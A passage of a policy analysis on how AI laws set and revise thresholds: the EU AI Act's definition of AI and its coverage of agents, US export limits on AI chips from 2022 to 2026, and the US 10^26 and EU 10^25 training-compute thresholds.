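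Neutral wording protects mainly against the first problem. With a definition broad enough to include ChatGPT, lawmakers still had to decide what to require of OpenAI, and they spent much of 2023 negotiating over that.

The opposite approach, defining AI narrowly and revising the definition often, is reasonable but only works if the revisions are quick. Companies would know whether the law covered them. Each revision would also force officials to look at a new technology before regulating it, whereas a broad definition extends old duties to products that nobody had in mind. The Council's 2021 draft would have made the Commission review the list of techniques every 24 months, and ChatGPT appeared a year after that draft. A delegated act can be fairly fast, since Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, with a possible three-month extension, whereas the Act itself took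 39 months.

Another weakness of a list of techniques is that the harm a system does may have little to do with how it works. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects women does the same damage whether its developers used a neural network or a much simpler statistical method. This is a good reason to define AI broadly and decide separately which uses need rules. But lawmakers also gave up the power to correct the definition by delegated act, and left the European Commission to issue guidelines, which can change how officials read the definition but not its wording. The Commission published the first version in February 2025, just after the definition had begun to apply, and described the guidelines as "designed to evolve over time".

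### Whether the definition covers AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, with little human involvement between steps. The Act doesn't define agents, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* finds that they satisfy every element of its final definition of an AI system.

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission agrees that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", though it describes its thinking as "only preliminary at this stage". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law-firm note from May, reports this as an update to the Commission's published answers. A month earlier, the EU's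 technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had been more cautious, saying that the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks, according to Bertuzzi's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (2026).

The functional definition therefore covers today's agents, though a technique-based one might have covered them too, since they rely on machine learning. Deciding which duties apply is harder, because it brings back the assumption about purpose. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) gives the example of an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, which is a listed high-risk use. The paper argues that the duties fall on the agent's provider, because a user cannot change the provider's intended purpose. But Article 25 of the Act weakens that argument by making a company the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose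 system in a way that makes the system high-risk. An employer could then be responsible for technical documentation on software that it did not build and does not fully understand.

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026), three and a half months after the deadline (Hogan Lovells, *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*). Under the draft, general-purpose systems count as high-risk unless the provider explicitly rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Council proposed a similar exemption in 2022. The Commission's draft rule is clearer for companies, but it also lets a provider exclude high-risk uses on paper when the system can still perform them.

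*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and calls the reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's foundational flaw. The paper argues that an agent chooses its own route to a goal, so its developer cannot foresee the steps it will take. This is partly overstated, because a developer knows which tools it has given the agent and can test what the agent does with them. The objection is stronger when an agent moves into a high-risk use without anyone asking for it. For example, a manager might tell an agent to spread a team's work more evenly, and the agent might start rating each employee's performance. Evaluating workers is on the Act's high-risk list, but neither the manager nor the developer chose that purpose.

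### The power to change the list of high-risk uses

The Commission kept the power under Article 7 to add, change or remove uses in Annex III by delegated act. A new use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement, and must pose a risk at least as great as that of existing uses. The list was contentious from the start. Seven months after the proposal, the Council's draft had added insurance, digital infrastructure and pollution control, and had deleted police use of AI to find patterns in large sets of crime data.

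The Commission must consider each year whether the list needs changing, but it does not appear to have used its power to amend it so far. It has had little practical experience to draw on because lawmakers have postponed the duties for these uses to December 2027. By then, two-thirds of the power's first five-year term, which began in August 2024, will have passed. The term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

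Agents don't fit easily into the list, because it is organized by use and an agent can have many uses. If agents created a serious risk outside the eight areas, the Commission could not add it to the list by delegated act. Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law. The Commission's first report on whether the annex needs new areas is not due until August 2028.

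## Export limits on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, while the EU was rewriting its definition of AI, the United States returned to regulating computers by numerical performance limits. The Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the chips that developers use to train large AI models. Officials had to choose a performance level that would keep separating those chips from ordinary ones as designs changed. In the 1990s the government had repeatedly raised its supercomputer limits, measured in MTOPS, as commercial machines caught up, but this time it planned to keep the limit fixed. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, designed products to fall just below the limit, and officials had to keep changing what they measured. In January 2026 they also began to consider sales of much faster chips.

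### Two tests built around the A100

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied a new control only to chips that met two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, which counted data exchanged with other chips but not traffic to and from memory. Applications to sell a covered chip to China faced a presumption of denial.

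Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that work at different levels of precision on one scale. A chip can often perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its score is the same at both. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

Both numbers fit Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020. Its 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second give a score of 4,992, 4% above the limit, and its interconnect ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The government deliberately matched the limits to the A100. In August 2022, it first told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement would also cover any future chip roughly equal to the A100 in both processing and chip-to-chip speed.

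A limit drawn around one product is easy to understand, but chipmakers can readily design around it. In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, which kept the A100's full processing speed but slowed the interconnect to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in March 2023. It exceeded the processing limit more than threefold, but its interconnect also ran at 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

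The two-part test relied on a prediction that chips with slow links would be poor for training. The prediction had some basis, because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave processors idle. But developers can also rearrange the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

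### Total Processing Performance and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect test. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), cited public comments, recent technology and a review of the first rule's effects. The bureau's new regulation, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explains more directly that officials had learned that some chips outside the limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". One of the bureau's replies to commenters in the same document states that it kept the interconnect test, though the new limits contain no interconnect figure.

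The regulation kept the processing limit of 4,800 and renamed the score Total Processing Performance, or TPP. Companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry, so the bureau also wrote clearer instructions for the calculation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The exporter uses the bit length that gives the highest result. The speed used is the chip's "dense" speed, which excludes shortcuts that skip zeros in the data. Manufacturers often advertise the faster speed, with the shortcuts. The table applies the formula to published 16-bit speeds. The figures for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X come from *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre company Introl. Those for the other chips come from Nvidia's specifications.

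| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed, trillions per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | 6.0 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

Removing the interconnect test brought the A800 and H800 under the control, because they had the same TPP as the A100 and H100. Manufacturers could still have avoided the limit by making smaller chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, for buyers to link together. The bureau therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres. For example, a chip with 800 square millimetres of processing circuits and a TPP of 8,000 has a density of 10. If the manufacturer cuts the design into four equal parts, each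 has a TPP of 2,000 but still has a density of 10.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip fell into the strictest category if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The A100's density is about 6.04, so the bureau had again set the threshold just below that chip. A second category, for somewhat weaker chips, began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Exporters had to notify the government before selling these chips to China, and officials then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

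The change created a new problem with consumer products. Gaming chips have fast processors but slow interconnects, so the old test had spared them. The 2023 regulation exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. The bureau wrote that this exemption should keep the limits from covering more and more gaming chips in future. Drafters rarely record how they expect a threshold to hold up over time. But the exemption's ceiling is also fixed, and Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card already on sale, exceeded it with a TPP of nearly 5,300. The bureau allowed sales of such cards once it had been notified. Apple's Power Mac G4 had run into a similar limit in 1999.

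According to the press release, the density test would "preempt future workarounds". By 2024 Nvidia was selling the H20 in China. Its TPP of 2,368 was 1.3% below where the second category began. Nvidia based it on the large H100 design but removed most of the processing power, so its density was only about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with its TPP would have been covered. The density test did make evasion expensive, because Nvidia had to use a full-sized piece of advanced silicon to deliver 15% of the H100's TPP. But the H20 fell outside both categories, and it was better at some AI work than one would expect from its TPP.

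### What the score leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. It doesn't include memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data from its own memory. The H20 has 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100.

Memory bandwidth matters most in inference, when a trained model produces answers. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's numerical values. A model with 70 billion values, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads 4 terabytes per second, so it can read the model about 57 times a second and produce at most that many tokens a second for a single user. The limit for an H100 is about 48. The H20's advantage shrinks when a company serves many users together, because each reading of the model then produces a token for every user and calculation speed becomes the limit again.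 Processing a long prompt also depends mainly on calculation speed.

Officials were mainly concerned with training when they chose 4,800 in 2022. Inference became more important from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Developers also began to use more inference during training, by having models attempt problems many times and rewarding the successful attempts. A chip that was slow at conventional training could still be useful for both kinds of inference. In December 2024 the bureau restricted separate sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast type that AI chips use, but Nvidia could still sell the H20, which contained that memory.

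Training at lower precision also weakened the limit, as officials could have anticipated from their own formula. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 can perform nearly 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or nearly 600 trillion 8-bit operations if its circuits support them. Developers who learned to train with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, could double the operations they got from such a chip without raising its TPP.

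### A limit meant to stay put

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the new policy in September 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 regulation includes comments that quote him as saying the United States had used a "sliding scale" to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" and now wanted "as large a lead as possible". The bureau agreed that its numerical limits might need to be re-evaluated over time but didn't promise to raise them as chips improved.

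Under a fixed limit, the gap between the best American chip and the best one China can buy widens as American chips improve. The H100's TPP was 3.3 times the limit. The B200, which Nvidia announced in March 2024, has a TPP 7.5 times the limit. A Chinese developer restricted to H20s needs 15 of them to match one B200's processing speed and must pay for the electricity, space and networking of 15 chips. If officials had multiplied the 4,800 limit by about 1.9 each year, the pace of the old supercomputer limits, it would have reached 39,000 by January 2026 and the B200 would have been under it.

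The government applied both policies at once. The 2023 regulation also contains the separate limit on whole computers, which developed from the supercomputer controls. That limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 and had risen to 70 by 2023.

The main objection to a fixed limit is that it gives China a growing reason to make its own chips. One commenter on the first rule expected that pressure on China would increase as chips made elsewhere became more advanced than those its developers could get. Another reported that the rule had already significantly boosted Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. The bureau acknowledged the risk but said it had aimed the controls at key items that were "not indigenously manufactured in China". It said it would watch for Chinese alternatives and adjust the controls if necessary.

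That reply contains a forecast that could stop being true if China learns to make chips with a TPP above 4,800. By outside estimates, Huawei's Ascend 910C, which reached customers in volume in 2025, performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of roughly 12,500, more than twice the limit. To replace American chips, Huawei also has to make the chip in large numbers. The 2022 rule restricted chipmaking equipment as well, and the argument over substitutes depends largely on whether those restrictions slow Chinese production more than the loss of American chips speeds it up. It is also hard to tell how much of China's progress is due to the controls, because its government was already spending heavily on domestic chips.

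### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the system to most of the world through the AI Diffusion Framework. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out, and most others received an allocation of computing power. The standard allocation for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for one buyer, about 1,700 H100s, didn't count towards this allocation, and companies that met security conditions could apply for more.

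Counting the allocation in TPP instead of chips meant that better chip designs couldn't increase the total processing power a country received. A country that switched from 50,000 H100s to B200s would receive about 22,000 chips with the same total. But the allocation did not grow with the largest training runs. At 40% of peak speed, 50,000 H100s would take about two months to perform 10^26 operations, enough to train one very large model by the standards of early 2025. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the same allocation would have been much smaller relative to the largest runs by 2027.

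The framework also controlled the weights of the most powerful AI models. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the US reporting rule. It exempted models whose weights had been published, as well as unpublished models less powerful than the best published one. The reasoning was that there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone can download. The threshold would therefore rise as companies published stronger models, and a Chinese company could have loosened the American export control by publishing a good enough one.

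On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime, so nobody learned how well these numbers would hold up over time. Officials said the framework burdened American companies and offended countries in the middle group. Chip limits for China stayed in place.

### From the H20 to the H200

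The government had meanwhile closed the gap that let the H20 through, without changing the published limits. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials were again using interconnect bandwidth as a test, eighteen months after dropping it, along with memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure. In July they told Nvidia that they would grant licences, and in August the company agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

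In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Sales of chips above the old limits still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

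Officials again seem to have built the numbers around existing products, this time setting the limit just high enough to let a particular chip through, where in 2022 they had set it just low enough to catch one. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, about 1% under the new limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H100, which the government had kept out of China since 2022, also qualifies. The level for the strictest treatment rose from 4,800 to 21,000 in a little over three years, an average of about 1.6 times a year. That is close to the pace of the old supercomputer limits, though the whole increase came in a single step.

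Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the change by saying that the controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's law-firm note *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. An H200 has less than half the TPP of a B200, so selling it preserves a lead, but a smaller one than a fixed limit would have produced. Supporters of the change also argue that it keeps Chinese customers from going to Chinese chipmakers.

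In other respects, the January 2026 rule shows that officials had learned from the A800 and the H20. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fit under 21,000. Exporters must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before each shipment. The bureau also capped total shipments of a model to China at half of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. That cap should grow more slowly as American buyers move to newer chips.

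*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If they were all H200s, their combined TPP would be almost 18 times the three-year allocation the abandoned framework had offered a middle-group country. But none had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, so the approvals are poor evidence of how much computing power China gained.

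A limit on exported chips also does not cover computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. In October 2023, the bureau asked for comments on companies that rent out access to chips over the internet. It published an interim rule on the subject on 16 November 2026.

### The year-end defence bill

Members of Congress have tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The AI Overwatch Act, before Congress in January 2026, would have required licences for advanced chips and given Congress advance notice of sales, following the procedure for major arms exports, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The SAFE Chips Act would have kept existing restrictions in force for more than two years. Congress had dropped the GAIN AI Act from the previous year's defence bill after the White House opposed it.

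By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had yet to pass the bill. The revised AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, further limiting China's ability to produce substitutes. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories.

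Accounts differ on how long the Blackwell ban would last. Eastland gives at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. They may have seen different drafts. The length matters because Nvidia already sells a newer generation, Vera Rubin, and Blackwell chips will keep falling further behind the best available. A permanent ban tied to Blackwell's performance would assume, as the 2022 rules did, that a fixed limit is worth keeping even as its drawbacks grow, and only Congress could reverse it. A ban that expired after 18 months would let lawmakers or officials decide again with newer evidence about Chinese chips.

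## The US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, the Biden administration issued Executive Order 14110, which required American companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order the first real-world example of a compute threshold. Officials believed that no existing model was large enough to qualify, but they expected developers to train larger ones. President Trump revoked the order before Epoch AI recorded the first model above the threshold.

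### What companies had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. These companies had to describe any current or planned training and how they protected it from attack, and report who held the model's weights and how the holders secured them. They also had to share the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon or copy itself to other machines. The order didn't require these tests, but Heim and Koessler expected companies to run them anyway to avoid looking irresponsible to the regulator.

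The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. It set three numerical thresholds. The last column of the table converts them into Nvidia H100 chips doing 16-bit arithmetic, on the assumption that chips run at 40% of their top speed during training.

| Threshold | What it covered | Rough equivalent |
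|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Any model | 29,000 H100s for 100 days |
| 10^23 operations | Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 29 H100s for 100 days |
| 10^20 operations per second | Computing clusters in a single data centre | 101,000 H100s |

Owners of clusters above the limit had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster right at the limit, running at 40% of its top speed, would need 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The order didn't specify how to count a chip's speed. About 25,000 H100 chips would have reached the limit if counted at their advertised 8-bit speed with zeros skipped.

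CIO Dive and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* both misreported the model threshold as a speed of 10^26 operations per second, a million times the order's threshold for a computing cluster.

All three numbers were interim. The Commerce Secretary had to define the conditions for reporting and then update them "as needed on a regular basis", in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The order set no date for the first update and no test for deciding when a number was out of date.

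The order also defined a dual-use foundation model as one that learns from broad data, works in many contexts, contains "at least tens of billions of parameters", and performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. In notes on the order published that November by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre explained that modifying a finished model can cost only a few hundred dollars and that safeguards are easy to remove with further training.

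The requirement that a model have at least "tens of billions" of parameters, or weights, became outdated. It excluded almost no models above 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token of training data. By that rule, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than a hundred times what Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024. By September 2024, Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, was telling reporters that developers were getting more out of smaller models. If the Commerce Department had lowered the compute threshold to cover those models, the parameter minimum could still have excluded them.

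### Why 10^26

The order gives no reason for the number. When the White House released the order, a senior administration official told reporters that the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market" and was mainly for the next generation of models, according to CIO Dive. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law-firm note from November 2023, repeats a similar account from *TIME* magazine. Someone at a White House briefing told *TIME* that an official had explained that the threshold would miss current models but probably cover the next leading ones. This account is third-hand but consistent with the official's remark to reporters.

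These statements explain why the threshold was higher than the estimated 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4. They don't explain why it was 10^26, since 5 × 10^25 would also have been above GPT-4's total, as would 10^27, though models would have taken longer to reach it. No official appears to have published a calculation. The drafters may simply have wanted a round number, and 10^26 is the first whole power of ten above GPT-4's total.

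Other people later gave reasons for the threshold based on what models can do. These reasons are compatible with the order but aren't evidence of what its drafters were thinking in 2023. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator should choose 10^26 only if it believes that no current model has worrying capabilities, even after fine-tuning and other improvements. ABC News reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who put the same number into a California bill, wrote in 2024 that it would exempt models that developers had already tested for dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount then expected for GPT-5, on the grounds that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models.

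Sara Hooker, who led the research nonprofit of the AI company Cohere, objected in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers to measure risk. She was right that nobody could have derived 10^26 from evidence of danger, because nobody had tested a model of that size. But her objection is weaker against a reporting requirement than against a restriction on models, because a government that wants to find out what unusually large models can do has to know about them before there is evidence of danger. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model that big. Under the order, its developer could have trained and released it after filing reports.

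The order explicitly called for forecasts in one provision, which directed the Energy Department to build tests that could assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", with attention to nuclear, biological and chemical threats. If those tests had produced results, officials could have used them to revise the 10^26 threshold.

### The lower threshold for biology

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. This lower threshold covered at least one existing model. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model, had crossed it by July 2024. Its developers had described the model in July 2023, three months before the order. In June 2024 an American start-up, EvolutionaryScale, announced the protein model ESM3 and reported training it with about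 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold.

The order doesn't explain the difference between the two thresholds. If the drafters meant to start above every existing model, as they did with general models, they set the biology threshold too low. They may instead have wanted reports on current biology models because they considered biology more dangerous.

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology. For specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, scaling laws are not well established, and data quality matters much more than it does for general models. These tools also need about a hundred times less compute, so many more laboratories can build them. At the 2024 prices in their paper, a run of 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which a university department could afford. Heim and Koessler were more open to a threshold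 for language models trained on large amounts of biological data, such as ESM3, though they found little research on scaling for these models either.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

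The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them rich technology companies. This range is surprisingly wide given that the bureau had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. It cited a public list compiled by researchers at Epoch AI for its statement that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

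The bureau also forecast that more companies would qualify over the next few years as AI developed, but noted that updates to the thresholds might limit the increase. Updates would do so only if they raised the thresholds, and the bureau did not discuss lowering them in the notice.

The bureau revised the definition of a cluster by raising the required network speed between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that they sit in a single data centre. A company could therefore not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between sites with fast enough links. The bureau also specified that a chip's speed should exclude gains from skipping zeros, which removed an ambiguity in the order. It clarified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Without that rule, a developer could have reported half as much training compute for the same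 work. The bureau left biology models to a separate survey and proposed to keep 10^26 for all others, without giving a calculation to support that threshold.

The period for public comments ended on 11 October 2024. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump took office.

### The first crossing

Anyone could have estimated in October 2023 when a model would reach the threshold. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, with growth of 4.5 times a year, the formula for a crossing date gives:

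t = ln(10^26 / (2 × 10^25)) / ln(4.5) = 1.61 / 1.50 = 1.07 years

That gives an estimated date of April 2024, less than six months after Biden signed the order. If growth were 4 times a year, the date would be May, and if it were 5 times, March. But Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model of that size. The first model Epoch AI records above the threshold is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, ten months after the formula's date and four weeks after Trump revoked the order on 20 January.

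Hardware probably caused part of the delay. To perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer needed about 29,000 H100s, or about 93,000 of the older A100s. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for its largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, and reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations. xAI began using a cluster of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Companies build clusters of this size in large steps, so the size of the largest training run can stay nearly flat for a year and then jump.

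Growth over a longer period supports this explanation. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 25 times as many as GPT-4. That is fourfold growth a year, the low end of the range Epoch AI had recommended for predictions. A forecaster could therefore have been nearly right about the average growth rate and still missed the crossing date by most of a year.

Developers had also found other ways to improve their models, such as having them reason for longer, as OpenAI's o1 does, and were putting more work into small models that are cheaper to run. It is hard to tell how much this delayed a training run of 10^26 operations, because most companies don't publish their training plans.

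A model's release date also doesn't reliably show when the order would have applied. Musk announced on 3 January 2025 that xAI had finished pre-training Grok-3. If Epoch AI is right about the model's size, xAI had passed the threshold while the order was still in force. ABC News reported in September 2024 that some companies had probably started building models of this size and, if so, were supposed to be sharing details with the government.

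The order's reporting duties covered planned training, but its interim threshold applied to "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could have argued that it owed no report until training had finished. The September 2024 proposal resolved this by explicitly covering runs planned within the next six months. Had its timetable already applied, a developer would have had to report by 15 July if it had planned by then to start such a run in October 2024. The department treats companies' submissions as confidential, so the public record does not show whether xAI or anyone else reported a run above the threshold.

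The official who expected the order to cover the next generation of models was roughly right about how the threshold compared with future models. But a new president could cancel the order at any time, and a training run that came a year later than the trend suggested left the government little time to use the order.

### The number after the order

By May 2026 the Trump administration was negotiating with leading AI companies over a new form of oversight, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The executive order that followed deals with AI and cybersecurity and relies on companies to take part voluntarily (DLA Piper, 2026).

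The threshold outlasted the order. The Biden administration had also used it in the AI Diffusion Framework, and lawmakers in California, New York and Congress have used it in bills and laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with compute above a threshold, which a presidential decree under the Act sets at 10^26 operations.

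In October 2023 the threshold was five times the compute used to train GPT-4, so it covered only future models. By the time South Korea's rules took effect with the same number, the largest known training run was five times the threshold. South Korea also requires companies to manage risks, whereas the US order required only reports. Heim and Koessler recommend a higher threshold for stricter duties, all else being equal.

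Anyone recalculating the threshold would first have had to decide what it should track. To stay at five times the size of the largest known training run, it would have had to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 operations by January 2026. If methods became three times more efficient each year, it would have had to fall to about 9 × 10^24 by then to keep covering the capabilities that 10^26 operations could produce with 2023 methods. The two figures differ by a factor of almost 300.

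Copying the number helps developers, who already know how close their models are to it and can more easily comply with several laws that share a threshold. But a legislature that copies it also adopts a judgement about the models of 2023. In a commentary on a draft report about AI policy for California, the Institute for Law & AI warns that thresholds should be expected to go wrong by default. For example, they may miss smaller models that have learned from the outputs of larger ones or that use more compute when answering. The institute also expects lawmakers to leave out a way of updating the number unless someone argues for it. The US order included one, but the Commerce Department never changed 10^26 in almost fifteen months. South Korea's government can change its threshold by amending the decree, without a new act of parliament.

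## The EU threshold of 10^25 operations and the power to change it, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, EU negotiators set the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, at 10^25 FLOP. The threshold in the US order, which President Biden had signed about six weeks earlier, was ten times higher. The negotiators also gave the European Commission the power to change the EU threshold without a new law. In January 2025, before the extra duties applied, France asked the Commission to use that power. Germany, industry lobbyists and several scientists later called for a revision too. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have made one.

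### Why 10^25

Before choosing a number, the negotiators had to agree on whether to bind developers at all. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of the mandatory duties that Parliament wanted. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) describes the compromise as layered, with basic duties for developers, fewer duties for those whose open-source models don't carry systemic risk, and the strictest duties for any model that carries systemic risk. The negotiators then chose training compute to determine which models belonged in the strictest layer.

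The Act doesn't explain the choice of 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the negotiators probably wanted to capture models as capable as the best of the time. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but does not represent the Commission's position. Its explanation fits the Commission's statement after the deal that the models above the threshold were OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, so the EU threshold was just below the leading models, whereas the US threshold was above them.

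The two thresholds therefore depended on different forecasts. American officials had to guess when a model would first cross 10^26. The EU's negotiators knew that at least one model had already crossed 10^25, and had to guess how long that number would separate the leading models from the rest. The Act bases systemic risk on "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission likewise describes systemic risks as coming mainly from the most advanced models "at any given point in time". The 10^25 threshold is fixed, even though the standard in the Act's definition rises as the best models improve.

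The resulting gap was predictable. The duties applied from August 2025, 20 months after the deal, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, they would be 10 times larger than at the time of the deal by August 2025 and 40 times larger by August 2026. Unless the Commission changed the threshold first, it would no longer distinguish the most advanced models by the time the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring it.

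### What happens above and below the threshold

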